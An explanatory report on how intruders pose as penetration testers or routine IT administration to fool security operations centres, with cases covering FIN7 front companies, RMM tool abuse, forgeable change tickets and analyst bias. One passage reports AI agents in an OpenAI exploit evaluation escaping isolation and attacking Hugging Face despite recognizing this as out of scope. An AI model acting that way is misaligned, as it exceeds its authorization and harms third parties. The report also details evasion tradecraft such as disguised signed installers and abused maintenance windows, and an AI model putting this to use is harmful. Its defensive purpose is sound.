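An intruder may also claim to work for a testing firm, and having a website and employees doesn't prove that the firm is legitimate. The US Department of Justice's *Three Members of Notorious International Cybercrime Group "Fin7" in Custody* announced charges in August 2018 against three alleged members of FIN7, a criminal group that prosecutors accused of hacking more than 100 US companies and stealing over 15 million payment card records. According to the indictments, FIN7 used a front company called Combi Security to recruit hackers and look legitimate. Its website offered penetration testing and listed several of the group's US victims as clients.

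The charges were only allegations then, but one of the three, Fedir Hladyr, later made a plea agreement. The US Department of Justice reported at his sentencing that he had joined FIN7 through Combi Security, which had no legitimate customers. The department said he had admitted that he soon realized Combi was part of a criminal enterprise.

After Combi Security was exposed, the group set up another firm, "Bastion Secure". Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* (2021) follows a source who applied for a job there. The firm's website was largely copied from a real security company's site, and one of its office addresses had belonged to a company that had since closed. It offered IT specialists between $800 and $1,200 a month, far less than criminal accomplices would have demanded as their share of a ransom.

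The first two stages of recruitment, an interview and some practice assignments, seemed fairly normal. In the third, the firm gave the source access to the network of a "client company" and asked for information about its administrators, shared files and backups. It supplied no legal documents to explain the access. It also required tools that would avoid detection and threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software on the computer used for the work. The firm's software carried a license in the name of "Checkpoint Software Inc", which resembles the name of Check Point, a real security company. Analysts identified the tools as ones FIN7 had used before and judged with high confidence that the group was recruiting unwitting staff for ransomware attacks.

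FIN7 used these firms to deceive job applicants, and neither account describes the group citing them to a victim's SOC as an excuse. The cases still matter to a SOC because an intruder may sincerely believe they are carrying out an authorized test. They could calmly answer an analyst's questions, name an employer and forward their assignment. Their sincerity would not show that the victim had given permission, because everything they knew about the test came from the criminals.

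Recorded Future's investigators made more progress by checking sources that FIN7 did not control. The administrators of a Moscow office tower confirmed that no company called Bastion Secure had space there, and Hong Kong's public register had no company of that name. A more careful group could pass these checks by registering a company and renting an office, or by claiming to work for a real testing firm. Only the supposed client can confirm that it hired the firm, and a SOC that protects the client can ask it directly. The companies on Combi Security's client list would not have confirmed hiring it, because they were victims.

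### The tester, the owner and the scope

A genuine testing firm under contract may still lack permission for a particular action. An action is authorized only if the tester is the person or firm the client hired, the client has the right to permit an attack on the system, and the action falls within the agreed scope. The scope usually sets out which systems the testers may attack, when, and how.

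In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that the state's judicial branch had hired. They set off an alarm and followed procedure by waiting for the police, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). They showed the deputies their authorization papers. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement giving the testers' side, six law enforcement officials told the men they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary.

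Nobody seriously disputed the first part of the authorization, since the men worked for Coalfire and Coalfire had a contract. The argument was over the other two parts. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such work. The judicial branch was responsible for the court records inside, but the county controlled the building. A sheriff's office in another county had received no warning either. The Iowa Legislature's *Legal Update* (2019) records that testers would normally notify the county sheriff to avoid the risk of harm, since deputies who respond to an alarm assume they may be facing criminals.

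The two sides also disagreed about the scope of the test. The state said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force entry into a building. But the Associated Press (2019) found that the $75,000 contract provided for a physical penetration test and named the Dallas County Courthouse among its targets. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) puts the number of authorized locations at five. In October 2019, the Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm investigating for the state courts had concluded that the contract was ambiguous and that the parties had misunderstood each other about testing after business hours.

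The testers' methods were also open to dispute. The contract barred them from forcing doors open or trying to subvert alarm systems. According to Krebs on Security, they found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and then worked the lock with a plastic cutting board pushed through the crack. A tester and a sheriff might disagree about whether this was a standard lock check or a break-in.

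Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanors and later dropped them. In January 2026, the defendants in the men's lawsuit agreed to settle it for $600,000. The men regard the settlement as confirmation that the judicial branch had authorized their work. It is some vindication, but the lawsuit ended without a court deciding who had the right to approve the test.

A SOC can run into the same problem when a company's systems sit on a supplier's equipment, or when a parent company orders a test of a subsidiary. The analyst may see a genuine letter signed by a manager who has no right to authorize testing on that machine. The deputies in Iowa checked the papers and were apparently satisfied, but they could not tell from the papers whether the judicial branch was entitled to approve the entry.

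In July 2026, an authorized test of AI models turned into a real intrusion at another company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI could authorize the evaluation on its own systems, but it had no right to permit an attack on Hugging Face and had not intended one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was out of scope for their tasks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, noted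 that the intruder's software seemed to be built on a security research tool, but the company still treated the activity as an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. On June 27, about two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to a sweep for open network ports inside its research environment. Responders traced the sweep to the same kind of evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for that advice, so the advice isn't evidence that staff dismissed the alert as expected test activity. Even after identifying the test, the responders still had to decide whether the agents were staying within its scope.

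## Intrusions presented as routine administration

An intruder who passes for an administrator can stay hidden longer than one who poses as a penetration tester. A penetration test lasts a few days or weeks, and someone in the organization has usually signed a contract for it, whereas routine administration is continuous and in a large organization nobody knows about all of it. An analyst who has doubts may therefore not know whom to ask. Intruders make their activity look routine through the tools they use, records that seem to approve the work, and the hours they work.

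### Remote-control software

IT staff who use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software install a small program, called an agent, on every computer they look after. The agent connects to a server, and a technician who logs in to that server can view the computer's screen, copy files to it and run commands on it. Many companies leave this work to a managed service provider, an outside firm that manages many customers' computers from one console.

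An intruder who installs an agent gets the same control without writing malware. Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* points out that the vendor has already signed the software and runs the servers behind it. Employees are also used to the IT department connecting to their computers, so they seldom question it.

Abuse of remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools rose during 2025. In its annual threat report, Huntress, which monitors more than 230,000 organizations, attributed 24% of all the incidents it saw that year to RMM abuse. Channel Dive, a trade publication, gives the share for 2024 as 7%. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Huntress found RMM abuse in 45% of its endpoint-related incidents in the first quarter of 2026. Endpoints are computers such as laptops and servers. Because the 45% figure leaves out attacks on online accounts alone, while the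 24% figure covers all incidents, the abuse did not necessarily double in three months.

Huntress has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells a product that finds and blocks unapproved remote access tools (Help Net Security, *Huntress Managed ESPM discovers remote access tools across Windows endpoints*, 2026). The figure from its competitor Blackpoint Cyber is lower but still large. According to *Blackpoint SOC Threat Pulse* (2026), intruders had installed RMM tools in 22% of the incidents the company handled over 30 days last summer, most often ConnectWise's ScreenConnect.

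All of these figures measure how often intrusions involve RMM software, not how often alerts about RMM software come from intrusions. If the IT department runs ScreenConnect on every machine, the analyst has to check how the copy that triggered the alert got there and who controls it.

### A genuine installer under a false name

Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri (2026), in *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access*, describe phishing campaigns that Microsoft saw in July 2026. The attackers sent emails about meetings, job offers, parcel deliveries and software updates. According to IntelFusions' *Phishing lures install two IT admin tools for backup access* (2026), links in the emails led to imitations of document-sharing and download sites, which directed victims to a file. The attackers hosted copies of it on their own domains and on mainstream services such as Dropbox and Amazon S3. The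 file was named to look like a Zoom installer, a PDF reader or an invitation, but it was a genuine, signed installer for MSP360, an RMM product. It needed administrator rights, so the attack depended on the victim accepting a Windows prompt.

According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse MSP360 to Deploy ScreenConnect in Dual-RMM Phishing Attacks* (2026), the installer then registered two background services, set MSP360 to start whenever the user signed in, and opened the firewall to MSP360's traffic. Through MSP360, the attackers ran a command in PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, that quietly installed ScreenConnect, giving them a second means of remote access. They used ScreenConnect to bring in more programs, then collected information and tried to steal credentials. Microsoft has not attributed the campaigns to any known group. In other attacks that month, intruders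 used Faronics Deploy Agent instead of MSP360 and then installed ScreenConnect.

An analyst who looked at each of these events separately could find a harmless explanation for it. The signature is valid. Management software normally runs as a service and starts by itself, and IT staff often use it to install other programs with PowerShell. An RMM tool that starts from a browser or an email program looks suspicious, but Huntress notes that IT teams email support links to users all day.

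An IT department has little reason to label its management software as a party invitation, so a mismatch between the file's name and the signed product is strong evidence of deception. Analysts will notice the mismatch only if they compare the two, and a rule that only checks for a valid signature would pass the file.

If the organization doesn't use MSP360, the IT department's routine work can't explain the installation. A supplier might still have installed the software to maintain its own equipment, or an employee might have done so to reach an office computer from home. Huntress concludes that defenders need a current list of the tools that belong on each machine, because neither the chain of processes nor the network traffic shows whether anyone approved the software.

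Intruders often install several of these tools. Markovic describes a case where a fake service agreement installed the RMM tool Tiflux, and the intruder then added UltraVNC, Splashtop and ScreenConnect to the same device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Use Fake PayPal Notices to Steal Credentials, Deploy RMMs* describes an attacker who posed as support staff on the phone in January 2026, persuaded an employee to install LogMeIn Rescue, and then moved to AnyDesk. The endpoint detection software raised no alerts, so a SOC that relied on it would have had nothing to triage.

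Two RMM tools on one computer are weak evidence of an attack, since companies accumulate such software. A tool that installs another soon after being installed itself is more suspicious. A company changing products will also use the old tool to install the new one, but it would normally do this across many machines, and the old tool would have been there for a long time.

### Who controls the installation

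If the organization does use the product in question, the useful detail is which account controls the agent. The Hacker News' *Operation BlueDash Deploys Level RMM and ScreenConnect via Fake Teams Update* (2026) describes a campaign that the email security company ZeroBEC investigated. The attackers used a fake Microsoft Store page to tell victims to update Microsoft Teams. The download fetched the official installer for Level, another RMM product, and enrolled the computer with the attackers' key.

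The Level software on such a computer is authentic, and a company that uses Level would have the same program on its other machines. The enrollment key, which determines whose console the computer appears in, is different. The attackers next checked whether the computer was waiting to restart, how its firewall was set and who its local administrators were. A technician might run the same checks at the start of a support job. ZeroBEC considers these checks a good opportunity to detect the intrusion because they came through an RMM account that the organization had not approved.

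Network addresses sometimes reveal an intrusion. TrendAI's *Living Off Trusted Software* describes intrusions in which attackers configured a signed ScreenConnect client to contact their own relay servers. Huntress warns that rogue installations contact the vendor's servers, as approved ones do. Both are possible because customers can run ScreenConnect on their own servers or in the vendor's cloud. An unfamiliar server is therefore a useful warning, but a connection to the vendor's servers doesn't show that the ScreenConnect account belongs to the organization.

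A remote access tool that has been installed for months may still belong to an attacker. In a case that Huntress handled, a user clicked a ScreenConnect lure in February and the attacker did not sign in until July. The attacker then got into the user's browser, created mailbox rules and sent spam from the account, which raised an alert. By July, an analyst could have found five months of records in which the software did nothing harmful. If the IT department had made its list of approved tools in April from whatever was already installed, the list would have included the attacker's copy.

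### When intruders take over the approved tool

Intruders can also attack through an organization's own remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays* reports that on November 11, 2026, an intruder with access to several ScreenConnect consoles sent commands to groups of computers. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* reports that this affected at least 288 computers in 48 organizations, about a third of them within the first ten minutes. The commands installed additional copies of ScreenConnect under the intruder's control and a set of malicious programs that Huntress named SCKit. A second wave two days later reached 205 computers.

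A customer's analyst would have seen the usual provider using the usual software to install a product that the provider already used. IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos* reports that SCKit stopped the legitimate client and replaced it with the intruder's copy, reusing the original's code libraries so that the computer still looked normal.

Splashtop reports that Huntress saw commands reach computers with no matching login, which set them apart from a technician's work. The logs linked them to RMM+, an extension that lets other software operate ScreenConnect without a technician at the console. The extension relied on a shared key, so it bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and its multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. A missing login doesn't prove an attack, because the extension is meant to let approved automation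 work without one. The analyst would need to know which automated jobs the provider runs. Most of the RMM+ installations that Huntress found were legitimate, but the providers had typically added them for a project and left them in place, so they may not have known which jobs were running either.

Splashtop competes with ScreenConnect and uses the incident to promote its own product, but the main facts it gives match other accounts. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* reports that ConnectWise found about 400 customer environments with at least one of five suspect extensions and disabled them where it could. ConnectWise found no evidence that anyone had broken into its own infrastructure. *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions* (Patil and Jasmin, 2026) reports that SCKit also contains code meant to spread from an infected computer to the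 technician who connects to repair it, but Huntress has not seen this succeed.

Intruders have targeted providers' systems for years. According to The Record, in 2021 the REvil ransomware group compromised 60 direct customers of Kaseya, an RMM vendor, and through them reached around 1,500 other businesses. A list of approved tools would not have helped those businesses, because Kaseya's software would have been on it.

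### Tools already on the computer

Living off the land means attacking with programs that are already on the system, such as PowerShell. Administrators use these programs daily, so their presence does not indicate an attack, and blocking them outright would stop legitimate work. Sophos' *Active Adversary Report* (2026) found that attackers abused legitimate tools about as much as in earlier years, and that organizations still failed to block whole categories of tools known to be abused.

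Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that combined built-in tools with RMM software. The intruders contacted employees through Microsoft Teams from outside the organization, posed as the help desk and persuaded them to grant a remote session. They then used PowerShell to download and silently install a malicious package. According to Gurucul's summary of the campaign, *Impersonating IT support* (2026), they next used valid credentials and Windows Remote Management, a built-in service for controlling other computers, to move toward the domain controllers, the servers that check users' logins.

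An administrator may well use Windows Remote Management to reach a domain controller, but the connection looks much odder if it starts from an accounting employee's computer. The Teams conversation is also evidence, because an outside account started it and a company's own help desk would normally use an internal one. A company with an outsourced help desk can't rely on that distinction unless it knows the provider's accounts.

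A script's origin can also show that it is malicious. In *From Invitation to Infection*, Stepanic and Bitam investigated a campaign in which a fake invitation started a script that used PowerShell and other built-in programs to install ScreenConnect. One of the alerts that exposed the campaign came from a rule for Windows scripts downloaded from the internet. The campaign had nevertheless gone largely unnoticed since March 2025. PowerShell would also have appeared in the logs if an administrator had started it, so only the earlier download distinguished the intrusion from routine administration.

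### Change tickets and typed reasons

If the tools look ordinary, the analyst may check the records of approved work. To open a change ticket, someone who wants to alter a system fills in a form, usually stating what will change, on which systems, why, when the work will start and finish, and who will do it. The ticket system records who submitted the form and when. A manager, or a committee if the change is risky, then approves or rejects the request. Many organizations approve certain routine changes in advance, so nobody reviews each one.

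Analysts find tickets persuasive because they normally come from outside the activity under investigation, with one person describing the job beforehand and another approving it. An engineer who asks for higher privileges may have to enter a ticket number, but some systems accept any number, so entering one doesn't prove that the ticket covers the job. An intruder might enter the number of a real ticket for somebody else's job. The analyst can often discover this by reading the ticket and checking whether it names the server, the engineer and the kind of work in question.

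Justification fields, where users explain why they need access, are weaker still, because in many systems nobody reads the explanation before granting it. Emergency access works this way by design. If a payment system fails at night, the engineer on call has to get in at once, so the organization grants access once the engineer types a reason and reviews it later. An intruder using that engineer's account can also type a plausible reason, but can't easily produce an emergency to match it. A real failure would usually have set off monitoring alarms, woken other people and led to complaints from users.

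How much of a ticket an intruder can falsify depends on which account or system they have taken over. The arrangements below are typical, but they vary by product and settings.

| What the intruder controls | What may be false | What is harder to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The description, reason, systems and planned dates on a new ticket; justifications typed in other systems | A second person's approval; the time at which the ticket system recorded the request |
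| An engineer's account and an approver's | The approval as well | The recorded times of request and approval; the memory of the two people |
| The ticket system itself | Potentially any field, including names, approvals and recorded times | Notification emails and backups that left the system earlier; the people named on the ticket |

Pre-approved changes remove the main obstacle in the first row, but their tickets may carry the same "approved" label as tickets a manager has reviewed.

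### Forgery that was possible

In October 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in the chatbot and AI agent software of ServiceNow, whose products many large organizations use for support requests and change tickets. An outsider without an account could have taken over an organization's ticket system by impersonating any user whose email address they knew. Neither multi-factor authentication nor the organization's normal login system would have stopped them.

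The attacker could then give instructions to ServiceNow's AI agents in that user's name. One agent, which ServiceNow supplied to customers as an example, could create records in any table of the database. AppOmni's researcher used this agent to show how an outsider could create an administrator account and log in with it. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of the report and removed the agent. When the details became public in January 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) repeated ServiceNow's statement that it had no evidence of active exploitation.

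AppOmni created an administrator account in its demonstration, but not a change ticket. A change ticket is also a record in a table, so an attacker could probably have created one under a real employee's name, and an administrator account would have given the attacker more options. It is less certain that a planted ticket would have passed a particular company's approval process. Because the attacker bypassed the company's login system, that system might also have no record of the supposed author logging in around the time of the ticket. A missing login is a fairly weak sign of forgery on its own, since people can stay logged in for hours.

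The same flaw let an attacker send support staff a chat message that seemed to come from a colleague. AppOmni considered the danger limited because replies went to an address the attacker did not control. An attacker could ask for a new account but could not answer questions about the request, so a support worker would have been safer asking a question and waiting for the answer before acting.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that intruders had broken into organizations through internet-exposed servers running SolarWinds Web Help Desk, a support-ticket product, and then moved towards other valuable machines. Microsoft's account presents the ticket server as a way in, which makes an exposed server worth attacking whatever tickets it holds.

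AppOmni's work therefore proves that forgery was possible, and the Web Help Desk intrusions prove that attackers reach ticket servers, but neither proves that an intruder has planted a ticket to mislead an investigator. The evidence for RMM abuse is far stronger, with hundreds of confirmed victims in the SCKit attacks alone. Intruders may also have little need for false tickets at present. In the RMM cases they blended in by using familiar software, and forging an approval would have taken extra work and risked discovery. That could change if SOCs begin to close alerts automatically when there is a matching ticket.

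### Working hours and maintenance windows

Analysts also judge activity by its timing. An administrator's login at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday attracts less attention than one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, unless the IT department has planned work for that Sunday. Organizations schedule maintenance for quiet times because it may interrupt services, so unusual activity at night can have an ordinary cause.

A major server change made during a regular change window is stronger evidence of legitimate work than a login during working hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that an IT department does 90% of its work in a 40-hour working week and that intruders strike at random hours. About 24% of intrusions would then fall within working hours, so a login at that time would be less than four times as likely under legitimate work as under an intrusion. Now suppose that the department makes 80% of its major server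 changes in a single four-hour window each week. About 2.4% of intrusions would fall in that window, so a major change at that time would be about 34 times as likely under legitimate work as under an intrusion.

But attacks that need an employee's cooperation tend to begin while employees are at work, even if the attacker has given no thought to looking normal. The MSP360 attackers needed someone to open a file and accept a prompt, and the fake help desk on Teams needed someone to answer. For an RMM tool that an employee has just installed, working hours are therefore probably close to worthless as evidence of legitimacy.

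A maintenance window is a better clue as long as intruders don't know about it. Many organizations publish the schedule to all staff, so an intruder with any employee's account may be able to read it. If a quarter of intruders read the schedule and waited for the window, the ratio of 34 would drop to 3. Some intruders can wait far longer than a week, as the attacker who left ScreenConnect unused from February to July did. Huntress doesn't suggest that this attacker was waiting for planned work, and the other intrusions described here don't show whether anyone deliberately chose a maintenance window.

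Planned work can also stop alerts from reaching an analyst at all. Restarting fifty servers would set off many alarms, so staff often silence alerts for those servers until the work is over, which can also hide an intruder on one of them. As with an approved scanner's address, the danger depends on how broad the exception is. An alert for stolen credentials will still get through if the exception covers only the alarms that a restart causes, but not if it covers every alert for the fifty servers.

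If the software keeps recording events while the alerts are off, an analyst can review the night's activity the next morning and look for anything the engineers didn't do. If recording stops too, the records will have a permanent gap. Sophos reports that missing records continued to make it hard for defenders to spot attacks, although it does not tie this to maintenance.

Intruders sometimes create exceptions themselves. The program that Stepanic and Bitam analyzed adds an exclusion to Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus software, so that it ignores some activity on the computer. Administrators add exclusions too, usually because Defender interferes with a legitimate program. An analyst can check when an exclusion appeared and which process added it. If a downloaded script added it minutes before ScreenConnect arrived, it was not added for maintenance.

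During a real maintenance window, the most useful comparison is between the planned work and what actually happened. Engineers updating a database have no obvious reason to read stored passwords on a file server, even if both machines are on the schedule. Activity that continues after the engineers log out needs its own explanation. The number of organizations affected can also help, but only for someone who can see activity across many of them. To a single customer, the SCKit commands could have looked like a provider's overnight update that started at an odd time. Huntress could see dozens of organizations receiving them within 90 minutes through several separate consoles, and unrelated providers were unlikely to have scheduled the same job for the same hour.

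## How human analysts judge benign explanations

Analysts expect alerts to have a harmless cause, which helps an intruder who imitates routine administration, even with a poor cover story. Two studies presented at the academic conference USENIX Security help explain that expectation. Researchers in one study asked analysts how they judge alarms, and researchers in the other counted what had set off the alerts at a working SOC.

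### Why analysts expect a harmless cause

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of which monitored other organizations' networks. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of the alarms at a single SOC. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

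Many of these "false positives" were benign triggers. A rule that reports outdated versions of Java, for instance, is right every time it fires, but many companies knowingly keep outdated Java. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that most alarms are of this kind, and they concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on interviews, and the responder and the lead analyst worked at different SOCs.

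In 2024, Yang, Chen and colleagues published a count of network alerts by cause in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. They also read the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which happened in the period covered by the alerts. They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 with help from two of the SOC's analysts.

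| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts in the third row, and 1,101 of those alerts came from a break-in at one database server. An analyst who always assumed that no attack had succeeded would have been wrong three known times in more than a year and a half.

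About 2.7 million of the benign triggers were purely informational, mostly reports that logging had failed. Excluding those, roughly 30% of all the alerts were for suspicious activity that had a legitimate cause. The true figure could be higher, because Yang and colleagues counted only clear cases and some of the unknown alerts were probably harmless too.

External penetration tests caused another 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the total. Most came from checks in early 2022 for a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Yang and colleagues identified the tests by the testing vendors' known addresses. This is a reasonable way to label millions of alerts, but it would have labeled an intruder attacking from a vendor's address as a tester. The count therefore shows how often a legitimate explanation was available, but not how often it was false.

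Analysts can also receive too many alerts to investigate each one. Automatic blocking dealt with 44.9% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Investigating them all would have taken more than 2,000 hours a day, even at nine minutes each, the quickest time that Banstola and colleagues recorded for a ticket at their university SOC. A team in that position has to judge whole types of alert at once, for example by listing the addresses that are allowed to scan the network. The team considers the benign explanation when it writes the list, and may not consider it again when an intruder sets off the same kind of alert.

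### Local knowledge and habit

Analysts decide whether an alert is harmless largely from what they know about the organization. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 17 of the 20 respondents said that awareness of the network's state was important for judging alerts, and none disagreed. One interviewee described a SOC that investigated heavy outgoing connections to another company before discovering that its customer had recently bought that company. Another interviewee checks customers' working hours after once being misled by a network that had no traffic on a Friday.

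Knowing about an organization can help an analyst spot a false explanation. An analyst who knows that an office closes on Fridays will notice an employee's login there on a Friday. If one company has acquired another, the analyst can ask which systems they are connecting, and be suspicious if data is leaving from a different one. But the acquisition also makes almost any transfer between the companies look reasonable, including one by an intruder who has broken into a server at the acquired company.

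Local knowledge is most useful when it is specific enough for the activity to contradict it. An analyst who is told that engineers are copying the payroll database to a particular server tonight can check the database, the server and the time. Being told only that two companies are merging is less useful, because nearly everything an intruder might do is compatible with a merger.

Analysts also learn from experience not to read much into a missing record. One interviewee's SOC saw a surge of ICMP traffic, which network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking team, who sat at the next desks, didn't know the cause. The traffic came from a new security tool that colleagues had deployed without telling the SOC.

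Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. At the supercomputing center, 384 internal addresses that were not on the list of approved scanners set off scanning alerts. Some belonged to web crawlers, and others to scanners that departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. The most persistent "attacker" from outside, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test its blocking system and never documented.

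An analyst who has traced a few unexplained scans to forgotten but authorized projects will reasonably guess that the next one has a similar origin. An intruder who scans that network may not need to forge a ticket, because so much authorized scanning there has no ticket either. Better records would help analysts clear harmless alerts faster and would make undocumented activity unusual enough to investigate.

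Badly written detection rules can create a similar habit. One customer of an interviewee's SOC sold a product whose name included the words "drop table", which is a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips commands into a database through a website. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off, presumably because it might also catch a real attack. An analyst could tell a sale from an attack by reading the message that triggered the rule, but may stop reading these messages after hundreds of false alarms.

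The analyst and the person with local knowledge often work for different companies. Interviewees said that customers don't always give an outside SOC their network diagrams, which may be classified, or tell it about changes. Analysts at these SOCs tend to report anything suspicious, partly because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The customer then decides what to do, and may answer that it already knows about the activity. A cover story therefore mainly has to convince the customer's staff, who know more about the work in progress but may be quicker to assume that a colleague is responsible.

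### Correct verdicts and poor reasons

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor evidence that fits an existing belief. The analysts Heuer described were prone to it because they picked the most likely explanation and then checked whether the evidence fit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Interviews and surveys can't measure either bias well, because participants describe their own work and nobody compares their verdicts with known answers.

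The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed seemed more inclined to distrust their tools than to trust them too much. They had little respect for alarms that came without a reason, and one said that vague alarms lead to no action. In the survey, 18 of 20 respondents thought that a human had to take part in detecting and first analyzing possible attacks. But this distrust can also help an intruder, because an analyst who doubts an alarm is more likely to believe that the activity is harmless.

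Only two of the survey's respondents used machine-learning tools, so the survey is a poor guide to analysts who now receive finished verdicts from a language model. Those analysts are more obviously at risk of automation bias. If the model classifies a forged ticket as genuine, the analyst may see only a summary that lists the work as approved.

A run of correct verdicts doesn't rule out either bias. An analyst who closes alerts whenever a ticket exists will be right as long as the tickets are genuine. A supervisor who reads the analyst's reasons for closing alerts, as well as counting errors, is more likely to find this weakness before an intruder exploits it.

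### Two SOCs facing similar attacks

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the advisory "A Tale of Two SOCs" (AA26-237A). Its red team had attacked two organizations at the same time with similar methods. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), Organization A provided government services and Organization B was in the water sector. The red team eventually took control of the Windows domain at both, which gave it power over user accounts and computers across each network.

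At Organization B, the SOC detected the first malicious programs as they ran and isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the alert as a medium-severity warning that a program had loaded an unexpected library file. Isolating the three workstations cut the red team's connection, so CISA's contacts inside the organization had to run the red team's program on a chosen machine for the exercise to continue. From there the red team found a password stored in plain text and used it to take over the domain. The SOC's speed didn't make the organization secure, but a real intruder without that help would have had to find another way in.

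At Organization A, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then reached sensitive business systems and the organization's cloud accounts, and read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organization learned of the compromise only when CISA disclosed it afterwards.

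Organization A's tools had raised alerts, rated low or medium, but analysts didn't act on them. Ordinary business activity had produced thousands of false positives, many with higher severity ratings. The organization also ran several SOCs with different endpoint tools, and none could see what the others saw. Analysts had no procedures for escalating an alert and little authority to respond. For most of the alerts, the reports don't suggest that anyone found an innocent explanation.

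In one known exception, analysts investigated a real alert on a server running System Center Configuration Manager, Microsoft software for managing large numbers of computers. They closed the alert as a false positive even though they couldn't work out who owned the server or, according to IntelFusions, what it did. They had no ticket or test notice, genuine or forged, to persuade them that the activity was benign.

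That was a bad decision even for a team with too many alerts. An unknown owner is a reason to escalate, because an intruder who controls such a server may be able to install programs on many other machines.

The exercise did not test forged evidence, since none of these accounts mentions a planted ticket or a false claim of authorization. It wasn't a controlled experiment either, because the organizations differed in much more than how their analysts judged alerts. In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says the difference had nothing to do with tools or maturity and credits Organization B's approach to triage and baselines (records of normal activity). A good baseline probably did help, but tools surely mattered at Organization A, where separate teams couldn't see one another's alerts.

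Real intrusions also go unnoticed without any cover story. In another advisory, CISA describes an intrusion at an agency that nobody detected for three weeks. The agency did not review its endpoint alerts continuously and missed one that could have revealed the intrusion earlier. At the supercomputing center, alerts about the compromised database server began at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker connected to it, and an analyst blocked the server at 7:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine on that network set off 0.14 in four hours.

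Investigators often can't tell afterwards what an analyst was thinking. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which a newly installed detection tool caught the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The researchers suggest that the staff may have been skeptical of the alarm. But if nobody wrote down a reason, an investigator can't easily tell whether analysts explained an alarm away or never read it.

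### Which artifacts persuade analysts most

Neither USENIX study ranks tickets, test names, tools and timing by how much they affect analysts' verdicts. The interviewees described clues that had helped them, but the clues they mentioned most often aren't necessarily the most persuasive. Yang and colleagues used vendor addresses to label past alerts and did not test how analysts responded to those addresses. CISA's exercise didn't compare the clues either, since nobody gave one SOC a ticket and the other a tester's name.

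The survey offers weak evidence that analysts rely more on familiarity than on severity ratings. About 58% of respondents said they process alerts according to their awareness of regular network activity, and 47% said they go by the severity rating. If familiarity does count for more, imitating routine work would be a good strategy for an intruder. However, the survey had only 20 respondents, so the difference is about two people.

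A proper ranking would require an experiment in which analysts judge alerts that are identical except for the accompanying artifact, such as a ticket or a tester's name. Each type of artifact would have to be genuine in some cases and forged in others. Otherwise, an analyst who trusts every ticket would score as well as one who checks them.

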